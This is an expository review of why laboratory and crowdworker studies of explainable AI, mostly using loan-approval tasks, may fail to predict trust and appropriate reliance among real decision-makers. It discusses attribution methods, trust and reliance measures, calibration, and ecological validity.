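# Why laboratory studies of explainable AI may fail to predict trust in real decision settings

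## AI explanations and the usual way of testing them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of the work concerns decision support systems, which advise a person who makes the final decision. Doctors, fraud analysts and welfare caseworkers use such systems. Since the late 2010s, researchers have run many experiments to find out whether adding an explanation to the advice makes people trust the system more, or helps them judge when to trust it. The experiments usually take place online or in a laboratory, with participants who do not make such decisions for a living. Critics doubt that the results hold in a hospital or a bank.

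Researchers often use lending as an example. A lender trains a model on past loans whose outcomes it knows. For a new applicant, the model uses the facts on the form to estimate the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. A loan officer looks at this probability and the application, then approves or refuses the loan. The most accurate models combine thousands of small calculations, and nobody can tell from these why the model produced a particular output. An explanation is information that accompanies the output and is supposed to supply that reason.

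### One applicant, four explanations

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from 32,581 public loan records and worked through one case in detail. The applicant is 34, rents a home, earns $92,000 a year, has no earlier default on file and wants to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The model puts the chance of default at 94%. An officer who sees just that number can only accept or reject it.

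A feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered the output. Here, loan size had by far the largest score, +0.33, and renting also raised the predicted risk. The loan's purpose (−0.07) and the applicant's income (−0.06) and age (−0.01) lowered it slightly.

Two methods of computing attributions are in wide use, and Pratama and Tseng averaged them. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among the players. The method starts from the model's average output over a sample of other applicants. It then fills in this applicant's details one at a time, records how far the output moves at each step, and averages those movements over different orders of filling in. The scores from SHAP alone add up to the model's output:

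f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

where f(x) is the output for this applicant, φ₀ is the average output and each remaining φ is the share that belongs to one input. LIME, the other method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the attributions. The two methods can disagree. On this model their top-ten lists had eight features in common, but LIME's first-ranked feature came eleventh under SHAP.

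Another approach is to show similar past cases. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built a display that finds the three applicants in the training data most similar to the new one. It shows the AI's prediction for each and highlights the entries that differ. For the 34-year-old, the officer would see three people with about the same income and a similarly large request, and would have to make the comparison unaided.

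A counterfactual states what would have changed the answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In a typical example from *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), the lender refused an applicant with an income of $30,000 and a balance of $200, but would have approved the same person with $35,000 and $400. For the 34-year-old, the counterfactual would probably concern the loan itself. It might be that the lender would have approved a request for $30,000, to use an invented figure.

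The newest form of explanation is a rationale written by a language model. It is appealing because few loan officers want to read a column of signed decimals. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) also points out that an officer and an applicant need different wording for the same decision. Pratama and Tseng gave the top four attributions to phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and asked for two or three plain sentences. The output was fluent, but it attributed the risk to the applicant's "age, income, and home ownership status" and added that the venture raised the risk further, when the computed attributions had age, income and the venture all lowering it. Age was not among the four attributions the model received, and the output omitted the size of the loan.

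That is a single case from a small model, and Pratama and Tseng caution that it gives no failure rate. But it shows that a rationale can read well and still misdescribe the calculation behind it. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) used a different test and reached a compatible conclusion, that language models are better at putting computed attributions into words than at replacing the methods that compute them.

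### What explanations were expected to do

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave the classic statement of the hope that if a system can give its reasons, people can check whether they are sound. They argued that this matters most where the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. A lender can measure a model's error rate, but it cannot list in advance every way the model might treat somebody unfairly or every odd application that might arrive. They thought that systems that sort mail by postal code need no explanations, because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works.

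In the 34-year-old's application, for example, the loan amount requested equals the annual income to the dollar. The applicant may want that much, or somebody may have typed the income into the wrong box. "94%" alone gives the officer no reason to check, but an attribution that puts most of the risk on the loan amount can direct the officer to the doubtful entry. The officer then has a good reason to refuse the loan if the entry is correct, and can overrule the AI if it is a typing error.

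An explanation should let people tell when the system is right and when it is wrong. This is harder than getting them to trust the system or follow its advice, which are two different things.

### A typical experiment

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) tested explanations with a web-based loan approval game. The fifteen participants came from university departments and nearby communities. Each read applications that listed details such as age, income and credit score, received an AI recommendation and made a decision.

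Each participant worked with two AIs, in varying order. One was right about 90% of the time. The other was right about 65% of the time, because Sunny had randomised 40% of the answers in its training data. Each participant stayed in one explanation condition throughout: no explanation, a basic feature attribution, a more detailed explanation with context, or an interactive version that answered questions about the decision. The procedure gives 15 scenarios per AI system, although an earlier passage mentions five.

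Afterwards the participants filled in questionnaires. The trust questionnaire used a five-point scale to measure their agreement with eight statements, including "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable" and "I am wary of the [tool]". (The appendix also describes the scale as running from 1 to 7, but the printed items have five options and the results use 1 to 5.) A second questionnaire asked how satisfying, complete and useful the explanation was.

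| Explanation | Mean trust (1–5) | Standard deviation | Mean rating of the explanation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.74 | 2.81 |
| Feature attribution | 3.51 | 0.62 | 3.42 |
| Contextual | 3.87 | 0.58 | 3.76 |
| Interactive | 4.22 | 0.61 | 4.15 |

Trust rose with every step, from 2.98 without an explanation to 4.22 with the interactive one, and the differences between conditions were statistically significant. The 1.24-point gap is almost twice the typical spread of scores within a group, which would be a very large effect.

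Sunny calls the results exploratory, and there are reasons to be wary of them. The study had fifteen participants across four conditions, an average of fewer than four per condition. Sunny writes that a power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs, supported this number for medium-sized effects, but Cau and Spano calculated that their own loan experiment, which had six conditions, needed 286. The table also lists an explanation-quality rating of 2.81 from people who saw no explanation. Most importantly, each trust score combines the good AI and the bad AI. Sunny reports that the experts among the participants adjusted their trust to the two systems, but gives no separate figures, so readers cannot tell from the published averages whether the interactive explanation helped people distinguish a reliable system from an unreliable one or just made both more appealing.

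Larger studies follow much the same plan. Cau and Spano recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research. Participants practised on eight loan applications, seeing the right answer after each, and then decided eight more without being shown the answers. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten applications, first alone and then again with the AI's advice. People who could consult explanations agreed with the AI in 85 to 89% of final decisions, compared with 74% for those who saw only its advice, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The design was still in use in August 2026, when researchers recruited 128 people on Prolific for *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) and asked how much they trusted explanations that a language model had written for seven scenarios.

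A working loan officer would bring several things to the task that Sunny's participants, and most of the others, lacked:

- Experience of lending. Sunny reports none. Cau and Spano's participants put their own at 1.83 on a scale where 1 means no experience and 5 means a great deal.
- Knowledge that is not on the form. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, separated real loan officers' decisions into a part that followed the recorded data and a part that followed "soft" information, the kind nobody enters in a database. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that officers at a small-business lender added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they gathered and used more of it. A participant in Sunny's *Trust in Transparency* (2025), an interview study with seven people and a similar loan system, made the same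 point from the applicant's side: "Real life is more than numbers".
- Something to lose. A bad loan costs the lender money, and a wrong refusal costs the applicant a loan. Sunny mentions no payment for good decisions, while Cau and Spano paid £0.12 for each correct one. Real stakes can also pull the wrong way. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less where their interests diverged from their employer's.
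- Room to adjust the score. Cau and Spano's participants could only accept or reject. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, gave a random half of a large group of real lenders a slider with which they could work their own judgement into the machine's credit score.
- People to answer to. A refused applicant may have a legal right to the reasons, and an employer has views on how staff should use the AI. Those views can change the outcome: ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.
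- Months or years with the same system, long enough to learn where it tends to go wrong.

### Three levels of evaluation

Whether these gaps matter depends on the experiment's purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim classified evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they do, and their classification is still the usual one.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as how few inputs it mentions. Pratama and Tseng's check on the written rationale is an example. A program can test whether each factor in the text was among those supplied, whether its direction matches the attribution, and whether the text includes the most important factor. Such tests are easy to run, but researchers still have to show that the stand-in matters to human readers.

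In human-grounded evaluation, people, often laypeople, do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the model will do. Sunny's loan game and the Prolific studies are both examples. Researchers can recruit many participants at modest cost and vary one thing at a time.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations in a real application, such as doctors diagnosing patients or officers deciding on loans. Doshi-Velez and Kim also included experts doing a shortened version of their task, but in the strict sense the term covers only real users doing the real task with real data. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, came close to the strict version with a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They found that the company's evaluators made markedly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information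 about the applicant and a machine explanation. Studies like this are slow, expensive and rare. Only about 20% of evaluations involve human participants at all, according to a count cited in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022).

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended simplified tasks, provided that they keep the essence of the real task. What that essence consists of was, they wrote, an open problem. Their candidates included how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and whether the user wants the reason for one decision or the general pattern. Researchers could vary each of these in inexpensive simulations. But to find out which ones matter, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and in each cell a measure of how well people did the real task with that method. Each cell would require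 an application-grounded study.

The inexpensive human-grounded studies therefore rest on the assumption that their results predict what application-grounded studies find, which only the expensive application-grounded studies can check. Sunny's participants gave the interactive system the highest trust ratings, and a bank might reasonably want to know whether its loan officers would do the same and whether their trust would be justified.

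## Trust, reliance and calibration

Sunny measured trust by asking people how far they agreed with statements about the loan AI. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju counted how often people's decisions matched the AI's. Researchers have called both measures trust, and the choice between them can affect what a study finds. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments from 2019. In one, Lai and Tan had people look for fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. They defined trust as the share of the AI's predictions that people followed, and explanations raised it. In the other, Cheng and colleagues explained a university admissions algorithm to people. They measured trust with a questionnaire, and the explanations made no difference to it. Scharowski and colleagues suspect that such differences in measurement are one reason researchers disagree about whether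 explanations increase trust.

### Trust and reliance

The usual definitions of trust come from research on organisations and on automation. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people at work as the willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. A manager who sends a new employee to negotiate alone with the firm's largest customer trusts the employee in this sense.

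*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applied the idea to machines. It defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It argued that trust guides people when fully understanding the automation is impractical, as it is for a loan officer using an opaque credit model.

Both definitions make trust an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is observable behaviour, such as an officer following the AI's advice or otherwise using it. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Lee and See called roughly the same failures misuse and disuse. They also noted that reliance is often a matter of degree, as when an officer takes the AI's figure and adjusts it.

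People tend to rely on what they trust, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, and hospital rules require the nurse to call a doctor after every warning. The nurse has seen many false alarms and thinks this is another, but makes the call. The hospital's records would show full reliance on the software by a nurse who distrusts it. Mayer and colleagues' theory allows for this. As Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, people can cooperate without trust when they are not vulnerable, and a nurse who follows the rule risks little if the alarm is false.

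A Prolific participant might judge ten fictional loan applications and then rate their trust in the AI five out of five. No applicant gets or loses a loan, and no bank loses money. Mayer and colleagues would call this confidence, because trust requires a risk. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) require that the person regard some outcome as undesirable and believe it could happen. A loan officer meets both conditions, since a default is costly and the credit score may be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor the quality of the model.

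Few research tasks pass this test. Jacovi and colleagues sorted the seven datasets in a language benchmark by how much reading they required and how serious a mistake would be, and judged only two or three suitable for studying trust. Their cut-off points were rough and do not establish how large a risk has to be. Cau and Spano paid participants small amounts for correct decisions, which gave them a little to lose.

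### Warranted trust and calibration

People's trust in a system is distinct from the system's trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues call a system trustworthy if it can do what the user counts on it to do. They call this expectation a contract and want researchers to state it explicitly, because a credit model might predict default well and still treat one group of applicants unfairly.

Trust in a system is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface is well designed. A developer with a large budget may produce both a good interface and a good model, so the model may never fail when this user relies on it. The trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse.

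They propose a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change how good the system really is, and measure trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Sunny's loan game could have served as such a test if Sunny had reported trust separately for each of the game's two AIs.

Calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on a system and how reliable it is. Researchers can assess it overall or case by case. If an AI is right about 80% of loans, a loan officer who expects it to be right about 80% of the time is well calibrated overall. But if the officer is equally confident in every recommendation, that confidence does not help identify the roughly 20% that are wrong. To be well calibrated case by case, the officer has to trust the right recommendations more than the wrong ones.

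Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time but makes its mistakes in a pattern. It might, for example, usually be right about one group of loan applicants and usually wrong about another. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't make the model more accurate, but it lets the user follow the model for the first group and ignore it for the second.

### Asking people about trust

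The simplest measure is a single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?", answered on a scale from 1 to 7. It takes a few seconds, so researchers can ask it after every case. Its weakness is that each participant has to decide what "trust" means.

A validated scale consists of several statements that researchers have tested together. Scharowski and colleagues mention a widely known 12-statement scale by Jian and colleagues as better suited to measuring an attitude than a count of behaviour. Such scales can cover several beliefs at once. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used ten statements about a fact-checking AI, covering its competence, its honesty, its developers' good intentions and the user's readiness to act on its information. Someone might think a product competent but doubt its maker's motives, and a total score would hide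 this. The paper's appendix also lists this trust scale under "subjective reliance", so trust and reliance were still being confused in November 2026.

Visser and colleagues argue that trust and distrust may be separate attitudes that a person can hold at the same time, which would complicate the scoring. For example, a loan officer might willingly use an AI and still check it closely. Sunny's questionnaire included the item "I am wary of the [tool]", and a combined trust score would count this officer's wariness as a lack of trust, although the bank may want the officer to be wary. Visser and colleagues admit that few researchers have tested the two-attitude theory.

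It is also unclear whether participants draw the distinctions that researchers build into their questions. For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited a representative sample of 418 people in the UK to assess an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions. Each participant saw 15 lesions, with the AI's melanoma score, a second score for how dependable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. For each lesion, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100.

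The three ratings were almost interchangeable. The correlation was 0.93 between trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 between trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, and 0.87 between trust and estimated accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that one rating could be calculated exactly from the other. Ventura and colleagues merged trust and trustworthiness in the rest of their analysis, and doubt that people can reliably separate the concepts without guidance.

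*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) used people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of their trust, and such high correlations between trust and perceived accuracy seem to support this. But trust is supposed to include a willingness to take a risk, and participants in the skin study took no risk. The lesions belonged to other people, and the only bonus was £1.50 for the 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy. When nothing is at risk, trust ratings may measure little besides expected accuracy. Patients deciding whether to see a doctor about their own skin might give more varied answers.

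Ventura and colleagues also gave participants a 30-statement trust scale before and after the task. Each participant saw one of five sets of lesions, and the AI's mistakes differed between sets. The set accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the slider ratings of trust but only 0.2% of the variation in the later questionnaire, so the longer, validated measure was less sensitive to what people had just seen the AI do. They found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but the statistical models used to track it were unreliable and participants never learned the true diagnoses.

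Even a perfect measure of trust would not show what people do. Scharowski and colleagues cite an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Trust ratings can also fail to match performance.

### Counting what people do

Agreement is the percentage of final decisions that match the AI's. It is easy to count, but it does not show whether the AI was right. It also includes coincidental matches, because an officer who ignores the AI will still match it whenever both reach the same answer.

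To measure influence, researchers ask participants to decide alone first and then again with the advice. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, the equivalent is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an officer first puts the chance of default at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 94% and settles on 67%, the officer has moved halfway towards it, so the weight is 0.5. These measures show that the AI changed somebody's mind, but not whether the change was for the better.

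Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore divided the disagreements according to who was right:

- Relative AI reliance starts from the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance starts from the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the original answer.

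Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad scores highly on both.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. About half saw only the AI's advice, and the others also saw which words had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without these explanations and 38.9% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance did not differ significantly (71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them). Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so measuring trust alone would have suggested that the explanations had no effect.

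The same data show why more trust is a poor goal in itself. Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch when it was right, but also more likely to give up a correct answer when it was wrong. Explanations can also have both effects. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions did, and to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

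Asking people to decide twice changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have committed to a first answer may over-rely less on the AI, or may cling to that answer, and they suspect that this helped keep relative AI reliance low in their experiment. Many workplaces also would not want the extra step. For example, a loan officer who sees the application and the AI's score on the same screen has no independent first answer to record.

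*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found no agreed method. Ten studies looked only at the final decision and whether the advice was right. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the person's decisions.

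These approaches can classify the same decision differently. Suppose an officer wants to approve a bad loan, the AI also recommends approval, and the officer approves it. Under the first approach, this is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case because the officer would probably have made the same mistake alone.

Raees and Papangelis argue that agreement, switching, overall accuracy and trust ratings cannot establish whether reliance was appropriate. They excluded studies that reported only such measures, so the 22 studies they included are probably more careful than the field as a whole. Yet 20 of the 22 used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

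### How a gain can reverse

The choice of measure matters a great deal. In a hypothetical example, people decide 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 80.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people follow | 60 of 80 (75%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) |
| Wrong advice that people follow | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Agreement with the AI | 70% | 85% |
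| Correct decisions | 70% | 75% |
| Gap between following right and wrong advice | 25 points | 12.5 points |

Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice gives the correct one. People are therefore correct on 60 + 10 = 70 cases without explanations and 70 + 5 = 75 with them.

People have become worse at telling right advice from wrong, even though agreement and accuracy have both gone up and a researcher could report a success. Accuracy rose because people follow the AI more in general, and it is usually right. They would have been correct on 80 cases if they had followed it every time.

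If the AI is right only half the time and people follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, their accuracy without explanations is half of 75% plus half of 50%, or 62.5%. With explanations it is half of 87.5% plus half of 25%, or 56.25%, so the explanations now reduce accuracy.

The turning point is easy to calculate. If the AI is right in a proportion p of cases, people follow right advice at rate a and wrong advice at rate b, then

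accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice by 12.5 points and the rate at which they followed wrong advice by 25 points. If the AI is right with probability p, explanations therefore change the accuracy of participants' decisions by 12.5p − 25(1 − p) points. They improve accuracy if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time and reduce it if the AI is right less often. A bank's AI could fall below that threshold if the economy changed after its training, or if the bank's officers consulted it only about difficult applications.

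The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If following wrong advice is twice as serious as rejecting right advice, the break-even point rises to 80%. The explanations would then bring no net benefit even in the original experiment, because the ten extra good decisions would only offset the five extra bad ones.

The table also cannot show whether the AI influenced anyone. If people ignored it completely and got 60 of the first 80 cases and 10 of the other 20 right, their results would match the "without explanations" column exactly. Their relative AI reliance would be zero and their relative self-reliance 100%.

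In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice based on several kinds of data, either as one combined recommendation or broken down by kind of data. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the combined advice and 3.8 with the breakdown. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%). The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

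Researchers often choose how accurate the AI is in an experiment. Schemmer and colleagues' model classified 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they picked the reviews so that participants saw it right on exactly half, because they wanted enough mistakes to study. Here the experiment may understate the benefit of explanations, which had helped when participants were wrong and the AI was right. If people changed their answers at the same rates in ordinary use, they would meet more of these cases. Applying such a result to a particular bank would require knowing how often people follow the AI when it is right, how often they follow it when it is wrong, and how often it is right about that bank's applicants.

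## Ecological validity and the argument against laboratory studies

Even if a bank knew exactly how often the participants in an experiment followed right and wrong advice, it would still need a reason to expect its loan officers to do the same. Psychologists have argued since the 1890s about whether laboratory findings apply to everyday life, and they now usually discuss this as a question of ecological validity. The term commonly means how well a study's task, people, materials and conditions represent the setting the researchers want to learn about.

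### Brunswik's idea

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a narrower meaning. People cannot directly observe much of what they need to know, so they infer it from cues. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains this with the example of guessing a person's age. Grey hair might be one cue, and its ecological validity is the correlation between how grey people's hair is and how old they are. Brunswik called the correlation between the cue and people's guesses cue utilisation. The two correlations can differ, because someone can rely heavily on a poor cue or ignore a good one.

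An AI's recommendation is also a cue, and experimenters often change how good a cue it is. Schemmer and colleagues' choice of hotel reviews, for example, lowered their AI's accuracy from 86% to 50%. If real and fake reviews are equally common and the mistakes fall evenly on both, then

correlation between recommendation and truth = 2 × accuracy − 1

so the selection cut the correlation from 0.72 to zero. A participant who decided to ignore this AI would have been right about the experiment and wrong about the model.

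Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. According to *Keep it real*, he accused psychology of a double standard because researchers recruited participants to represent a population but handpicked the tasks and materials. In a passage quoted in *Representative Learning Design and Functionality of Research and Practice in Sport*, he suggested that sampling situations properly might matter more than sampling people properly.

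Brunswik's alternative was representative design, in which the researcher specifies the conditions to which the results should apply and how the experiment represents them. For a study of lending, this could mean drawing applications at random from those a bank received last year. The sample would then have the usual mix of easy and difficult cases, and facts such as income and loan size would be related as they are in practice. An experimenter who varies income and loan size independently can separate their effects, but will create some applicants with combinations of the two that no bank would see.

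Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, complain that later researchers merged Brunswik's two ideas and then stopped defining the result. They compare the present debate to one between Edward Thorndike and Wesley Mills at the end of the nineteenth century. Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that they could open with a latch. Mills objected that a cat in a box cannot act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills called the situations unnatural without saying concretely what was wrong with them.

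Holleman and colleagues think Thorndike had a point. Because "the real world" has no definite properties, a study can only resemble a particular setting. They cite the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who considered a laboratory room a poor place to learn how children behave at home but a suitable one to learn how they behave somewhere strange. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly criticises researchers for using ecological validity as a "checkbox" for their own work and a "cudgel" against other people's. Anyone who criticises a loan experiment for lacking ecological validity therefore has to name the lender, or at least the kind of lender, and say which differences matter.

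### Internal validity, external validity and realism

Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the factor the researcher varied caused the difference in results. If the participants who saw explanations also had a better-designed screen, the screen rather than the explanations might have raised their trust. Laboratory studies are good at ruling out such alternatives because the experimenter controls nearly everything and can assign people to conditions at random.

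External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, places and times. Researchers usually want ecological validity for the sake of external validity, but a study can have either without the other. Banaji and Crowder made this point in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* (1989), against psychologists who had turned from laboratory experiments to studying memory in natural settings. A study on one hospital ward may represent that ward perfectly, yet its results may not hold at another hospital with different software and fewer staff. Conversely, an artificial experiment may reveal a habit that people have in every setting.

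Psychologists call a study's surface resemblance to the real situation mundane realism. They contrast it with psychological realism, which means provoking the same thoughts and feelings as the real situation. Both terms appear in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. A researcher can easily give a loan game mundane realism by copying a bank's forms and adding its logo, but these will not make a student worry about a bad loan.

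### Two difficult cases

*Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, a paper on sound environments, offers a practical test of ecological validity. The participants should represent the population of interest, the laboratory conditions should represent the real ones, and the task should prompt thinking similar to that in the real setting.

A study might have radiologists read old scans with an AI's help. The participants are ideal and the scans are real, but the working conditions differ from those in a clinic. Nobody's treatment depends on the reading, no colleague phones for a result, and the radiologist can spend ten minutes on a scan that would get two on a busy afternoon. To have enough tumours to analyse, the researcher may also include a far higher proportion of scans with tumours than a clinic would see, which changes what a sensible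 radiologist expects to find.

Whether this matters depends on the study's purpose. The study could be a good test of whether a highlighted region helps radiologists notice a tumour. It would be a weaker guide to whether they look at the highlighting during a normal shift, or would rely on it when a patient's health is at stake. Because so little is at risk, the study may hardly involve trust in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

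In another study, crowd workers (people who do small online jobs for pay) might classify invented shapes with an AI's advice and lose money for every mistake. No profession does this, so the study looks far less realistic than the one with the radiologists. But it might come closer to measuring trust, because the workers lose money when they follow bad advice. However, the loss is only a few pence and falls on the worker, whereas a radiologist's mistake mainly harms the patient.

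Ranking these two studies on one scale would be a mistake because they represent different features of a hospital. The radiologists' study represents its people and materials, while the crowd workers' study represents its risk on a small scale. If the researchers wanted to know how crowd workers use AI advice in paid work, crowd workers would be the right participants.

### The argument

Critics of laboratory studies rarely set out their case formally, but it comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

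- **Premise 1.** Laboratory studies of explanations differ from real decision settings in task, people, stakes, time, feedback and organisation.
- **Premise 2.** These differences change the effect that explanations have on trust, and perhaps even its direction.
- **Conclusion.** A laboratory result does not by itself predict trust in use.

The conclusion is only that the laboratory result is not enough to show that the same thing will happen in a bank. The result may still be correct, and the same thing may happen there.

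Premise 1 could not support the conclusion alone, because every study differs from its target setting in many ways, most of them harmless. Premise 2 concerns differences in how much explanations change trust. A difference in the overall level of trust is not enough. Suppose students rate their trust in an AI at 3.0 without explanations and 3.5 with them, while loan officers rate theirs at 2.0 and 2.5. The officers trust the AI less, but explanations add half a point in both groups, so a researcher who studied only the students would have predicted the officers' gain correctly. The prediction would fail if the officers' rating stayed at 2.0 with explanations or fell to 1.6.

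The same explanation could raise a student's trust in an AI and lower a loan officer's. A student who reads a list of the inputs behind a credit score might be reassured by how many the AI used. A loan officer might notice that the AI relied on an employment record that is usually months out of date. The officer's reaction would be better justified, because an outdated record can make the score wrong, while a long list of inputs doesn't make it right.

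Critics and defenders can still disagree about the burden of proof. A defender may say that people behave much the same in and out of the laboratory, so a laboratory result should stand until somebody shows that a particular difference matters. A critic may reply that whoever recommends explanations to a hospital should show that the differences do not matter. The critic's position is more reasonable where mistakes do serious harm, but it does not establish Premise 2, which requires evidence about how explanations work when readers are busy, learn the outcomes of their decisions or answer to an employer.

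### How researchers test explanations

Premise 1 is easier to check, because several teams have surveyed the research. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Sixteen were off topic, 109 did not test with people, and 128 did, which is 0.7% of the original total.

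The true share of papers with a human test is certainly higher, so Suh and colleagues' figure is best read as a minimum. A paper whose abstract mentioned "forty radiologists" but none of the chosen phrases would have counted as having no human test. Nora Smith, the librarian, says in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the project that deciding whether a paper used human evaluators "gets messy real fast". Other reviewers have found many more than 128 user studies, and Rong and colleagues cite a far higher share, about 20%. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their count were too low by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have a human test.

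It is also weak evidence for Premise 1, which is about the experiments researchers do run, because a paper without participants cannot give a misleading picture of how participants behave. Suh and colleagues' observations about the 128 papers are more relevant. In many of the papers, the participants were college students, even though the intended users of such tools include pilots, doctors and security experts. Some relied on two or three experts, and thirteen did not report how many people took part. In many, researchers asked participants little more than whether an explanation was "explainable", or had them compare it with a plainly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

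Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers that included user studies. They concluded that the participants and settings in most of the studies bore little resemblance to the real users and context of application, which is nearly the same claim as Premise 1. Most also lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which are random or irrelevant explanations used to test whether the content matters. This is a failure of internal validity. Without testing a meaningless explanation of the same length, researchers can't tell whether an explanation's content increased people's trust in the AI, and running the same experiment in a hospital would not fix that.

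An earlier review gives more detail. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to mid-2022:

| Feature of the paper | Share of 220 papers |
|---|---|
| Lay users only | 69.1% |
| Experts in the subject, such as doctors or lawyers, only | 6.4% |
| Experts in the subject together with technical experts | 4.1% |
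| No reason given for the number of participants | 88.2% |
| At least one conclusion about people or users in general | 68.2% |

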